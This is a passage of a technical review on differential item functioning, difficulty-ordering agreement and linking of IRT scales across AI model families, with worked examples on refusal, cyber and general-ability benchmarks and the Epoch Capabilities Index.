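One explanation is that the single score mixes several behaviours. Suppose the two developers' models are equally likely to refuse direct and copyright requests, but Anthropic's models have a tendency to refuse embedded requests that is one logit higher. Embedded requests make up about a quarter of the test, so Anthropic's models score about 0.25 logits higher overall. When models are matched on the single score, embedded requests look about 0.75 logits easier for Anthropic's models to pass, and the other items look about 0.25 logits harder. Matching on a separate score for embedded requests removes the difference.

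The same arithmetic is also consistent with a less reassuring explanation, in which the one-logit gap between the developers is real and the separate score absorbs it because the analysts estimate that score from the items they are testing. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The responses can't be used to decide between the two explanations, which differ only in how they define the construct. The gap is impact if refusing embedded requests is a separate attribute, but DIF if it is part of one general tendency to refuse harm.

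The factor analysis gives some support to the view that the attributes are separate, since it did not use developer labels. But differences in how developers train their models on embedded requests could alone produce a separate factor when all the models are pooled. A stronger test would look for the same factors among one developer's models, but 21 models are too few for that.

The number of flagged items falls less with looser cut-offs. With a 5% threshold for each item, about 20 of the 398 items should be flagged by chance. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 items under the single score and 50 under the three separate scores. The excess over chance therefore fell by about 60%, while the count under the strict cut-off fell from 13 to 1. Small differences between the developers may therefore remain within each type of request, though similarities among models from the same developer could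 also inflate both counts.

The single-score analysis may have had a technical problem too. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so a well-estimated two-parameter model should fit the training responses at least as well. The AIC values in the audit imply that it fit worse, with an average training log-loss of about 0.47, compared with 0.31 for Rasch. Stewart and colleagues do not specify which one-dimensional model they used to estimate the abilities for matching. If it was the two-parameter model, poor matching may have produced some of the 13 flags. Repeating the analysis with Rasch abilities or total scores would show how many.

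### Families on general-ability benchmarks

Zheng and Yang compared far more models, though only on general ability. Their study covered five families and five benchmarks, with between 1,823 and 5,000 models in each response matrix. To check that the DIF was not noise, they split the accounts that had published the models in half and estimated the family effects separately in each half. The same items tended to favour the same families in both halves, but no family had a consistent advantage across benchmarks.

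They then rescored the models on the half of the items with the least DIF. Overall rankings changed little, and only 2.5–4.2% of pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other were much less stable. On four of the benchmarks, 31–47% of these pairs swapped places, which was 17–29 percentage points more than with random item sets of the same length and similar content. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the low-DIF items caused no more swaps than random ones.

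Family differences account for only part of this instability. Close pairs within the same family also swapped more often than random selection would explain, by about 10 points on the four affected benchmarks. Differences between families added another 7–18 points. For hazard tests, this suggests that DIF is most likely to matter when two families' scores are nearly tied, but it doesn't show how large DIF would be on cyber or biology tasks.

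*RankLLM* (2026) used a cruder check to find questions that mainly one family gets wrong. In a pool of 30 models, a single family accounted for more than 90% of the weighted failures on 246 of 35,550 questions (0.69%), and that family was Qwen for 232 of them. The check did not match models on ability, so it can't separate DIF from impact. The count also depends on how many Qwen models were in the pool.

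Individual models can differ in the same way as families. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning items. It describes two models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers, and estimates how much each model's score depends on a tendency to do better on items with a particular correct answer. If a whole family shared such a tendency, the items with that answer would show DIF.

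### Grouping models by what they may have seen

Models can also be grouped by whether their training data could contain the test. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with release dates and found that it did not work. For 9 of the 11 benchmarks, a set of 12 models included none that predated the benchmark. A set of 69 models included a few older ones, but these were too weak to match with the newer models. On GSM8K, the estimated advantage of possible exposure was +1.7 logits when all items had equal weight and −0.8 when more precise estimates had more weight. The estimate became stable only when Xiao and Cheng chose a benchmark for which the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

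A comparison of families on a hazard test would have the same problem if one family contained only weak models and another only strong ones. Hardly any models could be matched on ability across the two families, so the result would depend on how the statistical model extrapolated.

Xiao and Cheng avoided this by comparing each model's accuracy on original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. They checked the method on versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals, after adjustment for differences in difficulty between the two wordings. Models trained only on legitimate practice data had no advantage on the originals. The method did not detect models that had trained on the paraphrases, but testing with newly written questions did.

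Among 47 public models, rankings on original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed unusually high scores on the original questions compared with both the paraphrases and the new questions. The largest gap between original and paraphrased questions was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Leaked questions therefore seem to have had little effect on comparisons between these families, but the models are old and the four benchmarks cover only general ability.

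### Humans and chatbots

Testing whether questions work the same way for humans and chatbots is easier in one respect, because thousands of people have already taken the same exam. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) used a 22-item school chemistry test and a 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. They ran six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 20 times each, for a total of 120 sets of answers.

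Logistic regression flagged 10 items on each test. Some of the differences between students and chatbots were very large even before matching on ability. On one chemistry item that required interpreting a diagram, students were right 92% of the time and chatbots 48%. On another, which tracked concentration through several dilutions, students were right 43% of the time and chatbots 92%. The chatbots were also less likely than equally able students to fall for traps familiar to chemistry teachers.

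Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 entrance-exam items. The published DIF directions for Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression are opposite on every item that both methods flagged, which suggests that one set of labels is reversed. The logistic regression labels match the raw scores, so they are probably correct.

As a placebo test, Zeinfeld and colleagues also repeated the analysis 50 times with random samples of students in place of the chatbots, so any flag had to be false. Mantel-Haenszel produced scattered false flags on both tests. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance exam, and in chemistry its frequent false flags were on three items that barely separated strong students from weak ones. The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression for items that separate the two reasonably well.

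The placebo samples consisted of different students, whereas the 120 chatbot results came from only six models. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the test probably understates the risk of false flags for chatbots.

This study cannot show whether the three families differ from one another, because it pools their results. A 48% success rate could mean that every chatbot was unreliable on the item, or that about half of them always got it right. But the placebo test would also work well for comparisons between families. Analysts could repeatedly split one developer's models at random and count how many items appear to show DIF between the halves.

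### Personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires provide some of the clearest evidence against invariance between humans and models. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues give the example of the item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. Such a difference would violate metric invariance.

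The comparison is an illustration, not a formal test. It treats repeated runs of one model as a population, and 18 of the 60 items dropped out because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. But other studies have found similar problems. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that when language models answer questionnaires designed for humans, the items often split into factors that follow their scoring direction rather than the intended traits.

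Measurement invariance can fail between humans and models but hold between model families, because all the families could differ from humans in the same way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) came closer to comparing families. Contreras wrote questionnaire items about behaviours such as excessive refusal and unrequested disclaimers, and found five factors in the answers of 25 models from 17 developers. When Contreras left out each developer in turn, 90–100% of the items stayed on their original factors.

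Only the verbosity factor depended heavily on one developer. Without OpenAI's four models, its similarity to the original factor fell to 0.61, on a measure where 0.95 or more counts as equivalent. But leaving out a developer's models does not test whether the factors hold within that group, which would require many more models from that developer.

Although the questionnaire had a stable structure, models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. A hazard test could likewise have a similar structure in every model family and still fail to measure what a model can do.

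### Prompt configurations as groups

The groups in a DIF analysis can differ by prompt instead of by model. In *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, each group is a prompt configuration, such as a particular order and layout of the answer options. The data cover five open-weight models and 6,005 configurations.

A new prompt can change a model's general performance and also make particular tasks harder or easier. The dissertation's statistical model therefore separates the overall effect of each prompt feature from any extra effect on individual tasks. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. Only a few tasks had unusual shifts in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks.

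Five models are too few to establish how families differ, but the results show how the effect of a prompt could be mistaken for a difference between families. Running each family under several formats would help separate the two. Changing the test's language can shift individual items much more, as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found.

### Hazardous-capability tests on a single scale

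Researchers have fitted IRT models to hazard-related tests without comparing model families. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter IRT model to 29 AI models' answers to the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. They coded the safe response as a pass, and a correct answer on WMDP counts as unsafe, so a model with high "safety ability" on this scale gets more of the questions wrong.

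The fitted scale ranked models almost exactly as their raw scores did, and its predictions of how often models passed each question had a typical error of about 4 percentage points. Neither result is evidence of invariance. Suppose one family passes a question 80% of the time and an equally able family of the same size passes it 40%. A single scale fitted to both could predict the overall 60% rate perfectly without showing this difference. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the item properties apply only to the set of models they tested.

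Questions in WMDP's biology section varied more in discrimination than those in any of the other five tests they studied. By choosing informative questions for each model, they could reproduce the full ranking fairly closely (a correlation of 0.90) with just 78 questions. Shortening a test this way is another reason to check for DIF, because a few questions that favoured one family would have much more influence on the short test than on the full one.

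*CWE-bench* (2026) places AI agents and 250 cybersecurity tasks on one Rasch scale, but does not test whether the tasks are equally difficult for different model families. The tasks emphasise defence over exploitation, and each agent attempted each task four times. On this scale, 66 tasks are above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that it should solve each of them less than half the time.

Cost is not a major obstacle to such a test on multiple-choice questions. Spagliardi and colleagues collected their WMDP results, along with answers to 11,435 questions from another benchmark, in one day for about $100. But a comparison of families would need more than the 29 models they tested, which would average fewer than six per family even if split among only five families.

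## Do model families agree on which tasks are hard?

DIF methods check one item at a time. An analyst can also estimate every task's difficulty separately in each family and check whether the tasks fall in the same order of difficulty across families. This comparison needs no anchor items, because making every task one logit harder for a family leaves the order unchanged. For the same reason, it cannot detect a shift that affects every task equally.

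### Spearman's correlation and Kendall's W

Spearman's correlation compares two orderings. If $n$ is the number of tasks and $d_j$ is the gap between task $j$'s two ranks, then without ties

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In an invented example, three families rank five cyber tasks from easiest (1) to hardest (5).

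| Task | Family A | Family B | Family C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

A and B differ by one rank on four tasks, so $\rho=1-24/120=0.8$. The correlation is 0.9 between A and C, and 0.6 between B and C.

Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of orderings, $m$:

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

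Here $S$ is the sum of squared differences between each task's total and the average total. The average is 9, so $S=76$ and $W=0.84$.

W ranges from 0 to 1, but unrelated orderings have an average W of $1/m$, not 0. That is 0.33 for three families and 0.09 for eleven. To compare values of W from different numbers of groups, it helps to convert them to the average Spearman correlation between pairs:

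$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

For the three families this is 0.77.

Ranks also don't show the size of a shift. Suppose tasks' shared difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, and each family adds its own random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Two families' orderings would correlate at about 0.94, yet their difficulties would differ by more than 0.64 logits on over a third of the tasks. ETS uses 0.64 logits as the size threshold for its most serious DIF category. If the shared difficulties had a standard deviation of only 0.5 logits, the same shifts would lower the correlation to about 0.5.

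### How much disagreement is noise

Two families can seem to disagree only because the difficulty estimates are imprecise. With 20 models per family, the standard error for a task of middling difficulty is about 0.5 logits. If the tasks' true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the two families' estimates would correlate at about $1/(1+0.5^2)=0.8$ even without DIF, so a correlation of 0.8 would not be evidence of DIF.

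Splitting one family's models at random shows how much agreement to expect. The analyst estimates difficulties in each half and correlates them, then does the same between families, using groups of the same size. Suppose random groups of 10 models correlate at 0.80 within each family, but 10 models from A and 10 from B correlate at 0.60. Correcting for noise gives

$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.80\times0.80}}=0.75$$

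so some of the disagreement is real. If the correlation between families were 0.78, there would be almost nothing left to explain.

A random split can still be misleading if it puts near-copies of one model in both halves, because they will agree more than separately trained models would. Zheng and Yang reduced this problem in their study of five families by keeping models from the same account in the same half.

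### Random subsets of models

Difficulty orderings barely change when analysts estimate them from a random subset of AI models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted Rasch models to six general-ability data sets, each with results from 4,354 to 5,870 AI models. They then refitted the Rasch models using random subsets of 25%, 50% and 75% of the AI models. The new difficulty orderings correlated with the originals at 0.998 to 1.000.

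With a thousand or more models, then, noise hardly affects the ordering of tasks. But the result does not show that families agree, because a random subset contains the families in nearly the same proportions as the full pool. Suppose 60% of 4,400 models belong to family A and 40% to family B, and one task is one logit harder for B. A random quarter of the pool has 1,100 models, and B's share will almost always be between 37% and 43%. The task's estimated difficulty will therefore be about 0.4 logits above its value for A in both the subset and the full pool, and the two orderings will match almost perfectly despite the DIF. Each subset is also part of the full pool, which raises the correlation further.

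Smaller checks have the same limitation. *RIDE* (2025) used 35 models to estimate the difficulty of 2,000 items, then added five more models and found almost no change in the difficulty ordering, but most of the data were the same in both fits.

*EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study also titled *RankLLM*, gave questions a higher difficulty score when competent models failed them. The question ordering from a random half of its 30 models correlated at 0.94 with the ordering from all 30. The ordering from open-weight models alone correlated with the full ordering at 0.96, but the ordering from proprietary models alone correlated with it at only 0.78.

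That lower figure could reflect a real difference in which questions are hard for each group. It could also arise because proprietary models tend to be stronger, and when strong models all pass a set of questions, their results don't show which of those questions are harder. In the same study, 58% of the questions were overly easy for the group of large models. Comparing open-weight and proprietary models of similar ability would help separate these explanations.

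Kordi and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models that had not contributed to the difficulty estimates. Their accuracy fell from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest, so the broad ordering held for these newer models. However, an average over a tenth of a data set can hide large shifts on individual questions.

### Family differences that repeat

Zheng and Yang split the accounts into halves, which gives better evidence on individual items. Estimates of how much each item favours each family had a median correlation between the halves of 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark, where pure noise would give about 0. Of the top fifth of items for DIF in one half, 32–39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% by chance. Among items in the top fifth in both halves, the favoured family was the same 44–73% of the time.

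Noise lowers these correlations, so the underlying family effects are probably more consistent than the correlations suggest. Zheng and Yang had also adjusted for 8 to 128 dimensions of ability, which may have removed some of the differences between families. The correlations do not measure how large the shifts are in logits, though, and a small shift can be as repeatable as a large one.

Whether an item will favour a family is also hard to predict from its content. Zheng and Yang paired 250 items that had high DIF in both halves with 250 similar items that did not. Two language models labelled the items on 13 features without being told which set each item came from, and none of the features reliably separated the two sets. Family effects were more predictable for groups of items. On the three benchmarks with several tasks or subjects, the groups with the most extreme family effects in one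 half showed effects in the same direction in the other half in 58 of 60 checks.

On general-ability tests, then, families probably share a broad ordering from easy to hard but differ repeatedly on some items.

### Shared mistakes between developers

Models from different developers often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on two general-knowledge leaderboards. On the first, which had 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the second, which had 71 models, the rates were 60% and 33%.

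These high rates can arise without shared training data or other common causes, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one of a question's three wrong options accounts for 75% of wrong answers and the other two split the rest evenly, two models that choose independently will match about 59% of the time when both are wrong.

After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company matched more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 points on the smaller one. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the larger leaderboard, where this information was available. This suggests that related models share some quirks on individual questions, as DIF between families would require.

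Accuracy sometimes mattered more than the developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched more often than two average models, by about 13 points on the smaller leaderboard and 5 points on the larger one. Stronger models may therefore be converging across developers. But errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because capable models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

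Two model families could always choose the same wrong option when both fail, yet differ in which questions are hard for them. For example, one could fail twice as many chemistry questions as the other. An analyst needs each family's pass rate on every question to compare difficulty orderings.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement, but its measure exaggerates how much the models agree. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes/no questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half the answers are yes, and two models' forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes. Their errors would still correlate at 0.86. The reported correlations are therefore very weak evidence that the three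 models have the same blind spots.

### The same models in different languages

Changing the wording of tasks can reorder their difficulties much more than randomly changing the model pool. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and gave 103 models 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages. All the models were open-weight, instruction-tuned and smaller than 20 billion parameters.

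The groups in this study are languages, not model families. The researchers fitted a separate IRT model to each language and compared the results. The table shows the results for the mathematics test, and its last column gives the average correlation between random halves of the AI models.

| Item property | W across languages | Average correlation between languages | Average correlation between halves, same language |
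|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.50 | – |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

With 11 languages, unrelated orderings would give a W of about 0.09, so discrimination is only slightly more consistent across languages than chance. Noise cannot explain this low consistency, because orderings from random halves of the models agreed far better within a language, even though each half had only 51 models and the comparisons between languages used all 102.

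The split-half check covered guessing and discrimination but not difficulty, which makes the correlation of 0.50 harder to interpret. Estimation accounts for part of the disagreement. When the researchers fitted the same responses with two methods, the difficulty orderings correlated at 0.93 on average across both tests.

The size of the shifts suggests that most of the disagreement is real. The researchers chose the 63 mathematics problems with the most stable ranks as anchors and tested the other 187 for DIF relative to English. On average, 48% of the tested problems showed significant DIF, with a range of 34% to 63% depending on the language. The average shift across the tested problems was 1.14 logits, whereas noise alone would produce an average of roughly 0.3 logits with about 100 models.

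The 48% overstates how common DIF is in the whole test, because the researchers had already set aside the most stable quarter of the problems. If none of those has DIF, the overall share is about 36%. On the general-knowledge test, an average of 32% of the tested questions showed DIF, ranging from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili.

Higher agreement on difficulty order did not always mean less DIF. Difficulty orderings were more consistent for science subjects (W = 0.65) than for other subjects (W = 0.56). Yet science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions had the highest share of DIF of any subject group, at 45%. One possible reason is that difficulties vary more in these subjects, so large shifts change fewer ranks.

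Dhar and colleagues also checked whether similar languages had inflated the agreement. When they removed the Indo-European languages from the mathematics test, W rose from 0.544 to 0.560, and they concluded that similar languages were not responsible. But reducing the number of languages from 11 to five also raises W's chance level from 0.09 to 0.20. The average correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.45, and on the general-knowledge test from 0.52 to 0.41. Closely related model families could inflate agreement in the same way.

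The study shows that a question's difficulty depends on how models process it as well as on the problem it contains. Families that process the same text differently could therefore disagree about its difficulty. The results do not predict how much they would disagree, because the same models answered different versions of each question, and a poor translation could make a question harder for all of them. Different families normally receive the same text.

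### Difficulty bands on CyBench

The closest evidence for hazardous capability is Meta's comparison of four models on the 40 CyBench tasks, which CyBench divides into difficulty bands. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Easy (14 tasks) | Medium (18 tasks) | Hard (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Code World Model | 7 | 2 | 1 |
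| gpt-oss-120b | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Llama did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, while gpt-oss did the opposite. This apparent difference in ordering depends on very few tasks. If gpt-oss had a 12.5% chance of solving each hard task, the other models' rate, there would still be a 34% chance that it solved none of the eight. Its soft refusals may also have kept it from solving a hard task.

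Llama's reversal is just as uncertain. A single success placed at random among the 26 medium and hard tasks would fall on a hard task 31% of the time. The band totals also do not show which tasks were solved, so the three models that each solved one hard task may all have solved the same one. In that case, the same hard task would be the easiest for all three.

All four models did best on the easy tasks, but together they succeeded at similar rates on medium tasks (5 of 72 attempts, or 7%) and hard tasks (3 of 32, or 9%), counting each model once per task. The difficulty bands are based on how quickly people solved the tasks in competition, and Meta notes that the bands do not always match AI performance. A task that people find hard may therefore be fairly easy for every model family.

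Other evidence on whether questions that are hard for humans are also hard for models is mixed. Kordi and colleagues found that school grade, question length and expert ratings were mostly poor guides to difficulty for models, with correlations usually below 0.3. One third-grade question, about what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is moving, was in the hardest tenth of its data set for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. In *EIP*, by contrast, 20 people judged which question was harder in each of 70 pairs, and their consensus matched the models' ordering 90% of the time. Individual judgments were much less reliable, and one person matched the models' ordering only 37% of the time.

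Meta's 12 private exploitation tasks provide little evidence about whether tasks have the same order of difficulty across model families. Each model solved only one or two of them, all from the easy band. These results are consistent with a shared order, but they cannot show whether it extends to the harder tasks. Meta's four models are also too few to estimate each task's difficulty separately for each family, so it remains unknown whether the order differs more across families for hacking tasks than for general-ability questions.

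## How do shifts in task difficulty distort a common scale?

Evaluators regularly add harder tasks to a suite as models improve. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark listed in *Data*, has 1,055 problems, but older models attempted only earlier sets of 713 or 880. Even an unchanged suite may need new difficulty estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their estimates, which are based on 192 models, may not hold for future models. Linking puts the separate sets of results on one scale, usually by matching the difficulty estimates for shared tasks. This assumes that the shared tasks are equally hard for both groups of models.

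### The linking constant

A Rasch scale has no natural zero, so analysts often place it at the average ability of the models they tested. Suppose an analyst fits one scale to family A's models and another to family B's, and the zero of B's scale lies $c$ logits above the zero of A's. A model with ability $\theta$ on A's scale then has ability $\theta'=\theta-c$ on B's. An anchor task with difficulty $b_j$ on A's scale should likewise have difficulty $b'_j=b_j-c$ on B's. The analyst does not know $c$, and estimates it from the average difference across the $m$ anchors:

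$$L=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j (b_j-b'_j)$$

If $k$ of the anchors are harder by $\delta$ for family B, their difficulties on B's scale are $b_j+\delta-c$ instead. The linking constant becomes

$$L=c-\frac{k\delta}{m}$$

and a model from B lands at

$$\theta'+L=\theta-\frac{k\delta}{m}$$

Every model in family B is therefore too low by $k\delta/m$, because the analyst has mistaken the anchors' extra difficulty for lower ability.

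With $c=2$ and three of ten anchors harder by one logit, seven differences equal 2.0 and three equal 1.0. Their average is 1.7, which is 0.3 logits too low. A model whose true ability is 2.3 is therefore placed at 2.0. On a task of difficulty 2.0 that has no DIF, its real chance of success is 57%, but the linked scale gives 50%.

Using more anchors reduces random error but not the error caused by shifts in difficulty. If 30 of 100 anchors have the same shift, the error is still 0.3 logits. Fitting all the responses together does not remove this error either, because each shifted anchor then gets a compromise difficulty that is wrong for both families.

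### Near a capability threshold

Even a shift that causes only a seven-point error on one task can hide many models that cross a threshold, because it applies to every model in the family. Suppose a developer must add safeguards when a model's ability reaches 3.0 logits, and family B's abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of its models truly cross the threshold. Those between 3.0 and 3.3 appear to fall below it, and they make up 6% of the family, or nearly two-fifths of the models that should trigger safeguards.

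If the three anchors were easier for B instead, the ability estimates for B's models would be 0.3 logits too high, and about 8% of the family would wrongly appear to cross the threshold.

Errors can also build up when each new suite is linked only to the previous one. If four links each place family B 0.3 logits too low, the total error is 1.2 logits. If the direction of each error were random, the typical total would be about 0.6 logits.

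### Shifts that cancel and shifts in discrimination

If three of ten anchors are one logit harder for family B and three others are one logit easier, the shifts cancel and the linking constant is correct. The scale still mispredicts B's performance on those six tasks, and the cancellation depends on keeping all six. If an evaluator retires the three easier ones, three of the seven remaining anchors are harder for B, and the error in the linking constant rises to 0.43 logits.

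Shifts in discrimination cause errors that grow with distance from the anchors' average difficulty. Under the two-parameter model, the analyst has to match the scales' units as well as their zeros:

$$\theta=A\theta'+L$$

One common method estimates $A$ by dividing the anchors' average discrimination on B's scale by their average on A's. Suppose the two scales already agree, so $A$ should be 1. The ten anchors have an average difficulty of 0, and each has a discrimination of 1 for family A. For family B, three of them have a discrimination of only 0.5. The average discrimination is then 0.85 for B and 1 for A, so the method estimates $A$ as 0.85.

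Estimated abilities in family B then shrink towards zero. A model at 1 logit is estimated at 0.85, and a model at 3 logits is estimated at 2.55. This could matter a great deal for hazard tests, since the most capable models have the largest errors and a check on average models might show almost no error.

### What the order of difficulty can show

If one linking constant is right for every anchor, moving between scales adds the same number to every difficulty and leaves their order unchanged. A real change in order therefore rules out a single constant. If task 1 is easier than task 2 for family A but harder for family B, then $b_1<b_2$ and $b'_1>b'_2$, so $b_1-b'_1<b_2-b'_2$, and no single constant can equal both differences. Estimation error can also reverse the order of estimated difficulties, so the analyst needs to rule it out first, but orderings do sometimes shift by more than noise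 would explain.

Tasks can have the same order of difficulty in two model families without being invariant. Three tasks might have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 logits for family A and −2, 0 and 3 for family B, which makes the third task one logit harder for B relative to the others. A shift common to all the anchors would not change their order either.

Rankings of models can mislead in the same way. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale from benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices were falling at constant quality. Zhu estimated that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, to 48% of their starting level after 12 months. Removing benchmarks flagged for possible contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year. The test did not compare model families, but it shows that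 the distances between models can change a lot while their order barely changes.

A rank correlation with another scale is weak evidence that a link is sound. *Messier* (2026) fits a Rasch model to AI agents' results and compares its ranking of 74 models with an established index, using ranks because the two scales draw on different benchmarks. Stretching either scale would leave the correlation unchanged, and moving one family by 0.3 logits might barely affect it.

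### Recomputing the link for each family

A more direct check is to compute the link separately for each group and compare the results. Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out this test of population invariance in 2000. They took a link that varies by group as a sign that the two tests are not interchangeable.

Suppose models from families A and B take both an old cyber suite and a new one. Ability estimates for A's models average 0.8 logits higher on the old suite's scale than on the new one's, and those for B's models average 0.5 logits higher. If the families have the same number of models, the pooled constant for linking the scales is 0.65, which is wrong by 0.15 logits for each family.

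Dorans and Holland summarised such gaps with a root mean square difference. When each link is a single constant, it is

$$\text{RMSD}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_g w_g(L_g-L)^2}$$

Here $L_g$ is the constant for group $g$, $L$ is the pooled constant, $w_g$ is the group's share of the models, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of ability. If $\sigma$ is 1.5 logits, the RMSD in the example is 0.10.

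This summary can hide a larger error for a small family. If family A supplied three-quarters of the models, the pooled constant would be 0.725. The error would halve to 0.075 logits for A but grow to 0.225 for B, while the RMSD would fall slightly to 0.09. Evaluators should therefore also report each family's error.

Different constants also don't show which suite caused the difference. The old suite might favour B, the new one might favour A, or the suites might require different mixtures of skills. If both suites disadvantage B by the same amount, the constants will be equal despite the bias.

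### Giving less weight to outlying anchors

Robust linking limits the influence of anchors whose differences are far from the rest. The simplest version uses the median difference instead of the mean. In the example with ten anchors, seven differences are 2.0 and three are 1.0, so the median is 2.0 and the error disappears. Other versions reduce an anchor's weight as its difference gets further from the centre. Giving the three outliers a fifth of the normal weight would cut the error from 0.3 to 0.08 logits.

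Robust methods work only if most of the anchors are sound. If six of the ten anchors were one logit harder for B, the mean would place B 0.6 logits too low, but the median would place it one logit too low. Robust methods can therefore make the error worse when a scaffold or prompt affects most of the suite.

They also need precise difficulty estimates. With 20 models per family, the difference in each anchor's difficulty between families has a standard error of about 0.7 logits, so a one-logit shift is hard to distinguish from sampling error. The standard error would fall to about 0.14 with 500 models per family, and the shifted anchors would be easy to detect.

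Reducing an anchor's weight can also change what the link measures. If all three outliers involve reverse engineering, giving them little weight would partly remove that skill from the link, even though it may be part of the construct.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a working scale of this kind that mainly measures general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

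Each item in the index is a whole benchmark, not a single question. Epoch AI applies the two-parameter IRT model to average scores. If $p$ is the share of benchmark $b$ that model $m$ should get right, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$$

The benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$ correspond to an item's difficulty and discrimination, and $C_m$ is the model's capability. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each.

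The index gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for all models, which amounts to assuming that the benchmark works the same way for every developer's models. The published uncertainty intervals depend on this assumption. For example, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, and the 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5 does not allow for a benchmark being harder for one family. The index uses no information about who developed each model, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that it makes no assumptions about how capability or difficulty relates to organisation.

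One argument for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Such correlations can be high even when some benchmarks favour particular developers.

Steeper benchmarks have more influence on a model's score. If several benchmarks are equally noisy and their difficulties are close to a model's capability, each one's influence is roughly proportional to $\alpha_b^2$. For a family that is too small to affect the difficulty estimates, a shift of $\delta_b$ on each benchmark then lowers its capability estimates by about

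$$\frac{\sum_b\alpha_b^2\,\delta_b}{\sum_b\alpha_b^2}$$

With equal slopes, this reduces to $k\delta/m$.

Epoch AI gives slopes of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks. Suppose a model has scores on four benchmarks, the minimum for inclusion, and one of those benchmarks is 5 points harder for its family. If that benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope and the other three have WeirdML's, the model's estimate is about 3.5 points too low. If the slopes are reversed, it is 0.2 points too low. The index's frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the first error equals three months of progress and the second less than a week.

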